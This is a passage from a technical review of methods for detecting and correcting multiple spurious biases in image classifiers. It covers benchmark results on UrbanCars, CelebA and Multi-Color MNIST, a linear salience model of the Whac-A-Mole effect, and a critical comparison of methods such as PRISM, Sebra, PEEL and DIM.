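They report the *in-distribution accuracy*, which weights the test groups by how common they are in training, and three gaps that measure how far accuracy falls below it. The background gap is the drop on images in which only the background conflicts with the label, the object gap is the drop when only the object does, and the joint gap is the drop when both do. They consider worst-group accuracy insufficient because it reflects only the images in which both conflict.

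They trained ResNet-50 networks, averaged six runs, and used bias labels on the validation set to decide when to stop. They gave Group DRO labels for both biases or for only one, and they also tested several label-free methods:

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
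| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Creager and colleagues, 1 epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| Creager and colleagues, 2 epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

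When Group DRO had only background labels, it nearly closed the background gap, but the object gap more than doubled. The reverse happened when it had only object labels. Three other methods that use bias labels behaved similarly. Across all four methods, the gap for the unlabelled bias grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9.

For two of the label-free methods, the result depended on how long the reference model was trained. When it was trained for one epoch, the methods reduced the background gap and widened the object gap. Training it for two epochs had the opposite effect, because the reference model had begun to rely on the object too.

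Some of these changes are small. Only about 125 test images have a conflicting object and no other conflict, so the increase from 11.2 to 13.3 points for Just Train Twice amounts to fewer than three images. The increases of 13 points or more are much harder to attribute to chance.

Every correction shrank the joint gap. Subtracting this gap from the in-distribution accuracy gives the accuracy on images in which both biases conflict, which is 28.4% with standard training and between 34.0% and 75.2% with the corrections. The corrections that hurt one group therefore helped the images where both biases conflict, which had been the worst-performing group.

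That isn't true of every technique for making classifiers more robust. CutMix, a general-purpose technique that pastes part of one training image into another, tripled the background gap to 45.0 points, and accuracy on images with two conflicts fell to about 10%.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points for a standard network and by 36 for a network trained with a method meant to reduce reliance on texture. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three images. Most of the other increases they found on ImageNet were also small, perhaps partly because they retrained only the last layer of each network.

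### Salience and the additive margin rule

Alavi derives when the effect occurs in a simple linear model. Each feature takes one of two values, and the features are independent of each other within each class. If a feature agrees with the label in a share $u$ of the training examples, its *salience* is the log-odds of agreement:

$$s=\log\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

A background that agrees 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to agree as to conflict, so its salience is $\log 19=2.94$. A feature that agrees half the time has a salience of zero. With independent features and unlimited data, logistic regression learns to add these log-odds, each with a positive or negative sign depending on which class the feature indicates.

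To remove a bias, Alavi replaces it with a random value in every training example, for instance by giving each car a random background. The bias then agrees with the label half the time and its salience falls to zero. Let $U$ be the biases that remain and $F$ the biases that conflict with the label in some group. If the core feature agrees with the label, the margin of that group is

$$M(F)=s_c+\sum_{j\in U,\;j\notin F}s_j-\sum_{j\in U,\;j\in F}s_j ,$$

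where $s_c$ is the salience of the core feature. The classifier is right if and only if $M(F)$ is positive.

Suppose that the core feature agrees with the label in 85% of examples, the background in 95% and the object in 90%. The saliences are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20, and the margins are:

| What conflicts with the label | No correction | Background removed | Object removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
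| Neither | 6.88 | 3.93 | 4.68 | 1.73 |
| Background only | 0.99 | 3.93 | −1.21 | 1.73 |
| Object only | 2.48 | −0.46 | 4.68 | 1.73 |
| Both | −3.41 | −0.46 | −1.21 | 1.73 |

Without a correction, the classifier is right when only the object conflicts, because the core feature and the background together outweigh the object ($1.73+2.94-2.20=2.48$). Once the background is removed, the classifier gets this case wrong, because the core feature alone is weaker than the object ($1.73-2.20=-0.46$). The lowest margin in the table still rises from −3.41 to −0.46.

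In general, removing a bias $j$ lowers the margin of every group in which $j$ agrees with the label, by exactly $s_j$. Such a group therefore turns from right to wrong if and only if

$$0<M(F)\le s_j .$$

Here, 2.48 lies between 0 and 2.94. With two biases, the condition is simpler if the user removes the stronger one first. The model then starts to misclassify the group in which only the weaker bias conflicts if and only if the core feature is no more salient than the weaker bias.

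The group in which all the remaining biases conflict with the label has the lowest margin, $s_c-\sum_{j\in U}s_j$. Each removal raises this margin, so worst-group accuracy can't fall. The classifier is right on every group once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the remaining biases. If the core feature agreed with the label in 92% of examples instead of 85%, its salience would be 2.44, and removing only the background would be enough to make every group correct. Removing only the object would not, because the remaining bias salience would be 2.94. Starting with the most salient bias therefore requires the fewest removals.

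### Lost support or greater reliance

In Alavi's model, the classifier gets more object conflicts wrong after the correction because it can no longer use the background, which used to help it get those images right. Its reliance on the object doesn't change, since the object contributes 2.20 to the total both before and after the correction. This differs from how people often describe the Whac-A-Mole effect, as greater reliance on the second bias.

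Reliance on the remaining bias can increase if the biases are correlated within a class. In the extreme case, the background and the object always coincide and agree with the label 95% of the time. Together they contribute 2.94, which the classifier might divide equally between them. If the user then randomizes the background, only the object, of the two, still predicts the label, and its contribution doubles from 1.47 to 2.94. Gradient starvation could lead to a similar increase in a real network, because removing the background bias restores the training signal for the object. The gaps reported for UrbanCars don't distinguish between lost support and greater reliance.

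The model leaves out other aspects of real training. With unlimited data, salience depends only on how often a feature agrees with the label. Early in training, the feature's magnitude also matters, so the bias a user finds first may not have the highest salience in the final classifier. In the model, a core feature that always agrees with the label would also have infinite salience and outweigh any bias, but real networks don't behave this way.

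Alavi separately treats the case where the core feature and the remaining biases agree with the label in every training example. Gradient descent then gradually approaches the linear classifier with the widest margin. The same additive rule holds, with each feature's squared magnitude as its salience, so a bias with a larger magnitude can outweigh a perfectly predictive core feature.

The log-odds rule assumes that the user randomizes the bias in every training example. If some examples stay unedited, the classifier keeps part of its weight on the bias. In a simulation that edited half of the examples, 35% of the predicted failures occurred. The widest-margin result doesn't change when some examples are unedited. In Alavi's test on composite bird photographs, the changes matched the theory in direction but were modest in size. Removing the background bias lowered accuracy on images with only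 a conflicting watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

### How the choice of metric changes the result

The worked example can also give accuracies. If the core feature agrees with the label in 85% of the images in every group, they are:

| Accuracy measured on | No correction | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images like the training data | 97.4% | 90.0% | 85% |
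| Only the background conflicts | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Only the object conflicts | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| Both conflict (worst group at first) | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| All four combinations equally common | 67.5% | 50% | 85% |

Once the background is removed, the object outweighs the core feature in every image, so the classifier follows the object. This would look like a complete success if only images with a conflicting background were reported, and like a disaster if only those with a conflicting object were. Worst-group accuracy would not change. The theorem guarantees that the worst case doesn't get worse, but raising a margin that stays negative doesn't correct any predictions.

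Results on real networks are less extreme but show the same conflict between metrics. When Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and ran Just Train Twice on it, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2%. The background gap shrank from 8.3 to 1.2 points, while the object gap grew from 10.1 to 16.4.

The gaps understate the damage because they are measured from in-distribution accuracy, which also fell, from 98.5% to 92.2%. Accuracy on images with only a conflicting object fell from 88.4% to 75.8%. On images with two conflicts, it rose from 37.1% to 75.7%.

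Whether this is an improvement depends on the images the classifier will be used on. Accuracy would rise from about 79% to 84% if all combinations were equally common, but would fall by six points if future images resembled the training data. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group, which is easy with two biases but soon becomes impractical as the number grows.

### Correcting frozen CLIP features

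Retraining a network isn't always an option. Many users freeze the weights of a large pretrained network such as CLIP and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested corrections for this setting on UrbanCars.

With no correction, a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings correctly classified 24 of the 62 images in the worst group (38.71%). PRISM prompts a language model for the likely biases, given the class names. It then generates descriptions of scenes in which the class and the suspected biases vary independently, and uses them to learn a projection of the embeddings that removes the biases. With PRISM, worst-group accuracy fell to 3.23%, or two images.

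A language model was unlikely to mention the cows and fire hydrants pasted next to the cars, so Mertia and colleagues replaced its output with descriptions that named the two true biases. Worst-group accuracy rose to 17.74% (11 images), still less than half that of the uncorrected classifier. With PRISM-mini, a simpler version that removes the bias directions without training, it rose from 11.29% to 20.97%.

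Mertia and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the two bias directions. They estimated each direction from text and found a cosine of 0.58 between them. Removing one direction completely would leave $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}$, or 81%, of the other's length. They suggest that the classifier then relies on this remainder, as in the Whac-A-Mole effect.

After the original PRISM correction, accuracy in the worse class fell from 68.6% to 32.3% on images with a conflicting background and from 65.3% to 33.1% on those with a conflicting object. Accuracy over the whole test set also fell, to 61.5%. These results fit general damage to the embeddings better than one bias taking over from the other, which should have improved accuracy for one kind of conflict. The correction probably removed part of the core feature too, a possibility that Mertia and colleagues also raise.

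The descriptions may have contributed to this. They call the classes "urban car" and "country car" but let the type of vehicle vary, even though vehicle type determines the label. One description of an urban car mentions an SUV, which UrbanCars counts as a country car. A method that learns to ignore incidental differences between descriptions could therefore have learned to ignore vehicle type, the core feature. Naming the biases wasn't enough for PRISM to succeed in this experiment, but it might have succeeded with better descriptions of the classes.

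PRISM sometimes helps. On BAR, a set of action photographs in which each action has a typical location, it raised worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7% when 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting. On Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 64.8%, so it can fail even with only one bias.

### Separating similar images from different classes

Mertia and colleagues propose a correction that uses no text and no guess about the biases. They observe that the background affects CLIP's embeddings about as much as the class (the type of car) does. Two images with the same class and background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowers it to 0.584. If two images from different classes are unusually similar, they are therefore likely to share a bias.

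They checked this by counting what such pairs have in common. There are 16 million pairs of UrbanCars training images from different classes, and 986 of them exceed the similarity threshold that they chose:

| What the two images share | All pairs | Most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bias | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |

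Nearly 95% of the selected pairs share at least one bias. Pairs that share only the object are barely more common than in a random sample, so most of the information about the weaker bias comes from pairs that share both biases.

The method multiplies every embedding by a matrix $W$, which starts as the identity and therefore changes nothing at first. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after this step, $P$ the set of similar pairs from different classes, and $Q$ a set of about the same size containing dissimilar pairs from the same class. Training adjusts $W$ to minimize

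$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in Q}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}).$$

The first sum pushes the similar pairs apart until their similarity falls to $m_{\text{push}}$, and the second pulls the dissimilar pairs together until theirs reaches $m_{\text{pull}}$. The user then trains an ordinary linear classifier on the transformed embeddings. Apart from choosing the two similarity thresholds and the two margins, the procedure needs only class labels. Mertia and colleagues choose these four values separately for each dataset using validation images, but a user without bias labels couldn't choose them by worst-group accuracy.

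The new method's headline result is a worst-group accuracy of 81.18%, compared with 61.29% for SEM, the best competing method. Both numbers match the results table, but the comparison applies only to classifiers that assign each image to the class whose text embedding is closest. SEM changes only the text embeddings, so a linear classifier trained on its image embeddings would score 38.71%, the same as with no correction. The new method also averages 81.18% with a linear classifier, so its advantage there is larger, at 42 points.

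Other numbers in the paper are less consistent. An ablation lists 83.87% for the full method, which is two images more than the rounded average of 50. More seriously, a single run in the supplement reached only 66.13% with the text-based rule, although the main table gives 81.18% with a standard deviation of 2.28. At 66.13%, the lead over SEM would be three images. The linear-classifier result is therefore safer to rely on. The uncorrected classifier's overall accuracy also appears as both 81.18% and 83.87%. The second is probably right because it matches the paper's stated 45.16-point difference from worst-group accuracy.

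Both parts of the objective, pushing and pulling, seem to be necessary. In the ablation, pushing alone gave 48.39% and pulling alone gave 6.45%, while the full objective without margins gave 79.03%. The method also worked when Mertia and colleagues made one class nine times as common as the other (80.60% with a linear classifier).

The choice of encoder mattered about as much as the correction. With SigLIP, another network trained on images and text, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.90% to 87.10%. With DINOv3, which learns from images alone, it rose only from 80.65% to 83.87%, a difference of two images. Using DINOv3 without correction would therefore have done nearly as well as correcting CLIP. Improvements were generally smaller on datasets with one bias than on UrbanCars with CLIP. On Waterbirds, for example, a linear classifier improved from 73.67% to 80.01%.

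The method depends on bias-conflicting images, because two images from different classes can share a background only if it conflicts with the label in one of them. A dataset without such images would contain no useful pairs. In a task with very similar classes, the closest pairs might instead have similar core features, and pushing them apart would not target a bias. The method also reduces reliance on the two biases without identifying either.

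### Noticing the effect without bias labels

A simple check compares the classifier's mistakes before and after the correction, using held-out images with ordinary class labels. In the worked example, removing the background bias causes about 81 new errors per 1,000 images and fixes about seven. The object conflicts with the label in all 81. A user who looked at those images together would see urban cars next to cows and country cars next to fire hydrants. Real mistakes would be less uniform, but the new errors should still show the second bias more clearly than the full list of errors.

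A drop in average accuracy is not enough to detect the effect, because a successful correction can also lower accuracy. In the example, removing both biases reduces accuracy on images like the training data from 97.4% to 85%.

If the user already suspects a particular feature, they can edit it in the images and measure how the classifier responds. Li and colleagues added a watermark to every ImageNet validation image, which lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Running the same test before and after correcting for texture or background would show whether the correction had made the classifier more sensitive to watermarks.

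The change in the classifier's score is more informative than the number of changed predictions. In the worked example, swapping the object for one of the other kind moves the score by 4.39 both before and after the background correction, even though it changes 18.5% of predictions before the correction and all of them afterwards. When more predictions change but the score moves by the same amount, the first bias is no longer offsetting the effect of the swap. If the score moves further, the classifier's reliance on the second bias has probably grown, provided the overall scale of the scores hasn't changed.

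Counting changed predictions can also miss a bias. When everything in an image agrees with the label, the uncorrected classifier has a margin of 6.88. Swapping only the background lowers the margin to 0.99, and swapping only the object lowers it to 2.48, so neither edit changes the prediction. Swapping both lowers it to −3.41, which does change the prediction. A user who tests one feature at a time and looks only at predictions might conclude from such images that the classifier uses neither the background nor the object.

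Any large edit can change a classifier's score, so Alavi recommends comparing the result with an edit of the same kind that leaves the bias unchanged, such as replacing one city street with another. If replacing a street with a forest changes the score no more than that, the change is probably due to the edit itself rather than the bias.

A user who doesn't know which feature to suspect can look for one in the most similar pairs of images from different classes. In UrbanCars, 60% of the pairs that Mertia and colleagues selected share the object, so a person who browsed a few dozen would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. After correcting for the background, the user can select the most similar pairs again using the new classifier's embeddings. If many of them still show a cow or a fire hydrant in both images, the object is the next feature to test.

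## Methods that try to separate several biases

Researchers have tried two ways to overcome the limit of an output that can describe only one bias. Some methods find one bias, neutralize it and look again, so each round needs to find only one new bias. Others record more about each image during a single training run and split that record into several parts.

### Rebalancing compared with deletion

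Finding biases one after another depends on how the user neutralizes each one. For the earlier example of 10,000 car images, with magnitudes of 0.5 for the car, 2 for the background and 1.5 for the object, the first gradient is proportional to $(0.5,\,1.8,\,1.35)$. After one step, the classifier misclassifies exactly the 500 images with a conflicting background.

One option is to give those 500 images 19 times their usual weight, so they count as much as the other 9,500. The background then agrees with the label half the time, while the object still agrees 95% of the time. A new classifier's first gradient is proportional to $(0.5,\,0,\,1.35)$, which has a cosine of 0.94 with the object axis. After one step, its errors are the 500 images with a conflicting object, so the second round identifies the object as clearly as the first identified the background. If the user rebalances the object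 too, the next gradient is proportional to $(0.5,\,0,\,0)$, which has only the car component.

However, the weights multiply, so the 25 images in which both biases conflict now count 361 times each and make up a quarter of the total weight. A few odd images among them could therefore have a large effect.

Another option is to delete the 9,500 images that the classifier already gets right, since they add little to further training. In the remaining 500 images, every urban car has a country background and every country car has an urban one, so the background predicts the label perfectly, with the original correlation reversed. A new classifier's first gradient is proportional to $(0.5,\,-2,\,1.35)$, so this classifier also relies mainly on the background. After one step it gets all 500 images right, so no errors remain that could reveal the object.

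### Ranking images by difficulty

Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, nevertheless use deletion. Their method ranks the images in each class from most to least biased. In every epoch, it does three things:

1. *Selection:* it permanently drops each image whose correct label already has a probability above a threshold.
2. *Upweighting:* it trains on the remaining images, multiplying each one's gradient by $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label.
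3. *Ranking:* it adds the dropped images to the end of the list, starting with those that had the highest probability.

On UrbanCars, the threshold was 0.75 and $\beta$ was 1.25, so the multiplier was $p^{0.8}$. The generalized cross-entropy loss has the same multiplier when $q=0.8$, which is close to the value Nam and colleagues used for their biased network. The multiplier is small for images that the network gets badly wrong, so they have little influence until the easier ones are gone.

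The method needs no bias labels for the ranking because it assumes that the harder an image is to learn, the fewer biases agree with its label. This can't hold for every image, since some are hard for other reasons, such as a car being partly hidden. The appendix to *Sebra* (2025) supports the assumption by showing that the training loss on UrbanCars falls much faster for images with the biases than for images without them.

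Sebra handles the reversed background because it keeps training the same network. Suppose its first epoch gives the same weights as the single step above. Sebra then drops 9,500 images, ranking those that agree with both biases (probability 99.7%) ahead of those with only a conflicting object (86%). The background is reversed in the remaining 500, so training on them reduces the large weight the network had put on it. By the time the 475 images with only a conflicting background reach the threshold, the weight on the background has fallen from 1.8 to about 1.05 and the weight on the object has risen from 1.35 to about 1.9. The network still gets the 25 images with two conflicts badly wrong, so they correctly come last.

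About 62% of the improvement on those 475 images comes from unlearning the background and 35% from relying more on the object. Kappiyath and colleagues saw similar forgetting in a real network. They tracked how well its predictions matched the background, the object and the type of car. The match with the background peaked first and then fell much further than in standard training. The other two peaked later, at different times.

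The result depends on when the method checks the threshold. If it checks earlier, when only the 9,025 images that agree with both biases have passed, deleting them leaves 975. Each bias agrees with the label in 49% of these, so the car is the only feature that still predicts the label by itself. Images with only a background conflict and images with only an object conflict then pass the threshold at about the same time, so their order is close to arbitrary.

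The selection rule also differs from the objective that Kappiyath and colleagues derive it from. Applied literally with the UrbanCars settings, the objective would also drop images whose correct label has a probability below about 3.5%, because the multiplier makes their weighted loss very small. It would therefore drop the 25 images with two conflicts in the first batch, along with the most biased images. The published rule does not drop images for having such a low probability.

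### What Sebra's ranking and accuracy show

Kappiyath and colleagues compared the ranking with the true order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Sebra scored 0.85 on UrbanCars. Ranking images by when the model learned them in standard training scored 0.12, and adding the selection step raised this to 0.79. An earlier method that relies on people to identify the biased features scored 0.40.

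This score is a poor test of whether the method separates the two biases. With UrbanCars's proportions, 97% of the comparisons between groups involve an image that agrees with both biases, and only 2.5% compare an image that conflicts only with the background bias to one that conflicts only with the object bias. A method that only separated images with any conflict from images with none would score about 0.99. The separate peaks during training are better evidence that the network learned the biases one after the other.

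To correct for the biases, they train a final network on all the images. Besides using the ordinary loss, they pull each image's embedding towards those of later-ranked images in its class, which probably share fewer of its biases. They push it away from images with the same class and rank, which probably share more. Subtracting the reported gaps from the in-distribution accuracy gives these accuracies, with smiling as the label on CelebA:

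| Dataset | Images | Standard training | Sebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | Like the training data | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| UrbanCars | Only the background conflicts | 82.3% | 86.0% |
| UrbanCars | Only the object conflicts | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| UrbanCars | Both conflict | 28.4% | 75.2% |
| CelebA | Like the training data | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| CelebA | Only gender conflicts | 73.7% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | Only age conflicts | 94.4% | 81.7% |
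| CelebA | Both conflict | 52.7% | 68.3% |

On UrbanCars, accuracy improved greatly on images with two conflicts and fell by only 1.7 points on object conflicts. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, close to the 75.7% of Group DRO, which had labels for both biases. On CelebA, however, accuracy fell by almost 13 points on images where only age conflicts, a clear case of the Whac-A-Mole effect.

Sebra also raised worst-group accuracy on sentence pairs from 66.8% to 72.3%, and accuracy on the action photographs in BAR from 68.0% to 75.4%. Kappiyath and colleagues chose the settings for UrbanCars and CelebA on a small validation set with bias labels. They used no bias labels for BAR, so that improvement best indicates what a user without them could expect.

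The ranking can help someone notice biases, though it doesn't identify them. By looking at images from different parts of the list, Kappiyath and colleagues found two unplanned biases. Car colour predicts the urban class in UrbanCars, and bird colour predicts the landbird class in Waterbirds. The end of the list is harder to interpret because mislabelled images collect there too. *Sebra* also warns that when classes are unbalanced, repeated deletion can leave mostly one class and cause the ranking to fail.

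### Testing one edit at a time

Alavi replaces the assumption about difficulty with a direct test. The procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), works in rounds:

1. Propose types of edit that should leave the true label unchanged, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them and discard results in which the main subject seems to have changed.
3. Measure how far each type of edit moves the classifier's score on average, compared with edits known to be irrelevant.
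4. Check a random sample of the accepted edits by hand or with another model, and reject any type that changes the true label too often.
5. Retrain on edited images, then repeat until no proposed edit moves the score more than the irrelevant ones do.

In Alavi's linear model, this method finds biases in order of salience, the log-odds that a feature agrees with the label. Randomizing a feature leaves it unchanged half the time and otherwise changes the score by twice the feature's salience, so the average change equals the salience. The background has a salience of 2.94 and the object 2.20, so the first round ranks the background higher. After retraining, randomizing the object still changes the score by 2.20 on average, so the second round finds it.

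The test in step 3 can't distinguish a bias from the core feature, since replacing a cat with a dog also moves the score. PEEL relies on step 4 to avoid treating the core feature as a bias. In an experiment with composite bird photographs, Alavi included an edit that pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. Step 3 flagged this edit along with the real biases, but step 4 rejected it because all 50 sampled edits were bad. Without step 4, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

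In one test, a model had to tell cats from dogs in small photographs to which Alavi had added four biases: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. With standard training, the model correctly classified 99.2% of images like the training data but none in the worst group. PEEL found all four biases in every run, and the order in which it found them had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their salience. It raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, about the same as when Alavi corrected for all four known biases directly (70.9%).

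Group DRO reached only 34.4%, even with group labels. If the four biases are independent within each class, the expected number of training images in which all four conflict with the class label is 0.05 ($8{,}000\times0.05^4$), so there are usually no such images to upweight. Editing images creates the missing combinations, which neither rebalancing nor ranking can do.

Alavi then added four more biases, so that each image had eight. Changing one rarely changed the prediction, because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no biases in three of five runs, while PEEL's score test found all eight.

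### The gap between exact and generated edits

These results rely on exact edits, which are possible because Alavi assembled the images from separate parts. UrbanCars also allows exact edits, and PEEL raised worst-group accuracy there from 20.0% to 94.1%, while the best method that uses group labels reached 86.9%. When the edits came from an image generator, PEEL's worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% and ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% between runs.

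The generated edits rarely damaged the main subject, but on the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. Alavi concludes that the image editor limits the method more than the search for biases does. On CelebA, the generated edits didn't help (42.8%, against 44.8% for standard training). In one run, the check rejected the edit that changed gender and kept one for beards and an irrelevant one. The other two runs kept no edits.

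In another version, a language model proposes the candidate biases instead of a person. A model captions images that are difficult for the classifier and images that it classifies confidently, and the language model turns the differences between the captions into hypotheses. On UrbanCars, this method named both the background and the object as biases. With exact edits, though, the language model only had to match its hypotheses to the benchmark's known edits. Under scoring rules Alavi fixed in advance, the names were correct on four of five datasets by the lenient rule and on two by the strict rule.

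### Removing directions between training rounds

Another way to make a network use a second feature is to stop it from using the first. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trains a network, takes a singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, and keeps the three strongest input directions from each. He then trains a new network with the gradient

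$$\nabla W\,(I-VV^\top),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the directions from all earlier rounds. This blocks any change along those directions. He also removes them from the weights themselves.

Each test image combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Both halves predict the label perfectly, so the training data contains no examples where they conflict. An error set would therefore be useless, and rebalancing would have nothing to upweight. Yunis tested which half a network used by swapping one half for its counterpart from the other class. At first, swapping the digit made almost every prediction wrong, while swapping the photograph had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photograph made more than 70% of predictions wrong.

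The method needs no labels beyond the class and no conflicting images, but it doesn't determine which half should count as the bias. Someone also had to know what to swap to see the switch. The later networks also made more errors on new images because the photographs were harder to classify.

The method didn't scale to larger image classifiers. Yunis combined features from several rounds and tested them on a related task. Accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for ordinary networks trained from different random starting points. The networks' embeddings were about as similar to one another in both cases. He suggests that perpendicular directions can carry the same content. For example, a strip of sky on the left of a photograph and one on the right involve different pixels, so the directions that detect them are perpendicular, but both reveal the background.

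### Decomposing the training record

*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents DIM (Decomposition, Interpretation and Mitigation), a method that looks for several directions within a single training run. After each epoch, DIM records whether the prediction for each image was right, the classifier's output and the loss. With 50 epochs, this gives 150 numbers per image instead of the single right-or-wrong mark that Jain and colleagues used to find their one direction.

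DIM then applies *partial least squares* to each class separately. If $z$ is an image's CLIP embedding and $r$ is its training record, it finds the unit vectors $w$ and $h$ that maximize

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w\cdot z,\;h\cdot r).$$

The vector $w$ is the direction in the embedding that best tracks some pattern in the training record. The method subtracts from $z$ and $r$ whatever this direction and pattern explain, then searches the remainder for the next pair. It assigns each held-out image to the direction on which it scores highest and treats the directions whose images have the lowest accuracy as the problems to fix. To name a direction, it retrieves matching images and captions from a large public collection, and a language model summarizes the captions.

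In the car example, suppose the record has two entries for each image: whether the prediction was right after the first step, and whether it was right later, when the classifier misclassified only the 25 images with two conflicts. Within a class, the first entry varies only with the background, so the first direction is almost exactly the background axis. The second entry also depends on the object, so the method finds the object axis after subtracting the background. With only the first entry, it would have stopped after one direction. But the second signal is about 27 times weaker than the first, so with real images it could easily be lost in noise.

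Zhang and colleagues tested DIM on CIFAR-100, where each broad class contains five known narrower ones. They matched the directions with the CLIP embeddings of the narrow classes' names and scored the similarity:

| Method | Similarity score | Weak subgroups found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 3.06 | 18 |
| Domino | 12.20 | 14 |
| DIM without the training record | 10.76 | 21 |
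| DIM | 22.97 | 23 |

The training record clearly improved the match. The resulting score of 22.97 looks low but is probably close to the highest possible on this test, because the method scored only 22.03 when Zhang and colleagues gave it the true subgroups instead of the training record.

DIM's result in the second column is less impressive. This column counts how many of the two weakest narrow classes in each of the 20 broad classes a method identified, out of 40 in total. DIM found 23, only two more than the version without the training record. Guessing two of the five narrow classes in each broad class would find 16 on average.

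The narrow classes are also not biases, since a beaver, for example, is a kind of aquatic mammal. Zhang and colleagues came closer to the original question by applying DIM to a set of ImageNet photographs known for strong spurious features. For "balance beam", DIM's summaries mentioned children playing and an event on the uneven bars, and for "dog sled", people skiing on snow and groups of dogs. These are plausible biases with separate names, but nobody edited the photographs to check whether the classifier relied on features such as the snow or the children.

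When Zhang and colleagues added training images that scored highly on the two weakest directions, accuracy on the two worst narrow classes rose from 24.8% to 35.6% and from 33.6% to 45.1%. Adding images chosen with Jain and colleagues' single direction raised accuracy to 33.7% and 41.9%, so most of the improvement didn't require several directions.

### Clustering the conflicts

In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues look for separate groups of images instead of directions. They first train a classifier with a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it rely more on the bias. Then they cluster the held-out images of each class, using this classifier's outputs and CLIP embeddings. The outputs help separate conflicting images from aligned ones, and the embeddings help keep each cluster to one theme.

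They tested this on photographs of six kinds of object in six contexts. Each object had one usual context, which left 30 conflicting groups. For each of these groups, they took the best-matching cluster and measured the share of its top ten images that belonged to the group. With the strongest correlation between object and context, this share averaged 62%, compared with 27% for Domino and 19% for Jain and colleagues' method. The clusters were also easy to name. For birds, which usually appeared on grass, the clusters included birds on water and birds at sunset.

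However, the method assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute. It can therefore find several ways a class departs from its usual context, but not two biases that act on the same image, as in UrbanCars. It also divides each class into 36 clusters, a number the user sets in advance, so a person still has to merge clusters that show the same thing.

### Better accuracy without separate biases

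Two other methods aim to correct for several biases without describing each one. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduces DebiAN, which trains two networks in turn, a discoverer and a classifier. The discoverer splits the images of each class into two groups on which the classifier performs as differently as possible. The classifier then trains to reduce that difference, and the discoverer looks for a new split.

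They tested it on Multi-Color MNIST, in which the colour of the left half of each digit's background agrees with the label 99% of the time, and the colour of the right half agrees 95% of the time. Early in training, the discoverer's split was related to both colours, while Learning from Failure's biased network picked up only the left one. This shows that the discoverer detected both biases, but not that it could tell them apart, because a split into two groups can't represent two biases separately.

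Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione (2023), in *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells*, instead try to choose the best epoch for collecting errors. After each epoch, they average the embeddings of the correctly classified images in each class and divide the embedding space into *Voronoi cells*, one per class, each containing the points closest to that class's average. They then measure how far the misclassified images lie from the cell of their true class and use the predictions from the epoch when this distance is greatest. They train the final network with more weight on the misclassified images and penalize it for carrying information about the wrong classes predicted for them.

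Nahon and colleagues report these accuracies on Multi-Color MNIST:

| Method | Neither conflicts | Only right conflicts | Only left conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 97.1% | 27.5% | 5.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% |
| Creager and colleagues | 100% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 10.9% |
| DebiAN | 100% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% |
| Voronoi-cell method | 100% | 90.9% | 77.5% | 24.1% |

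The network trained with Learning from Failure switched from using the left colour to using the right one. The two newer methods avoided this, and the Voronoi-cell method had the highest average over the four columns (73.1%). This is an improvement, which Nahon and colleagues present as success with several biases, but the network still misclassifies three quarters of the images in which both colours conflict.

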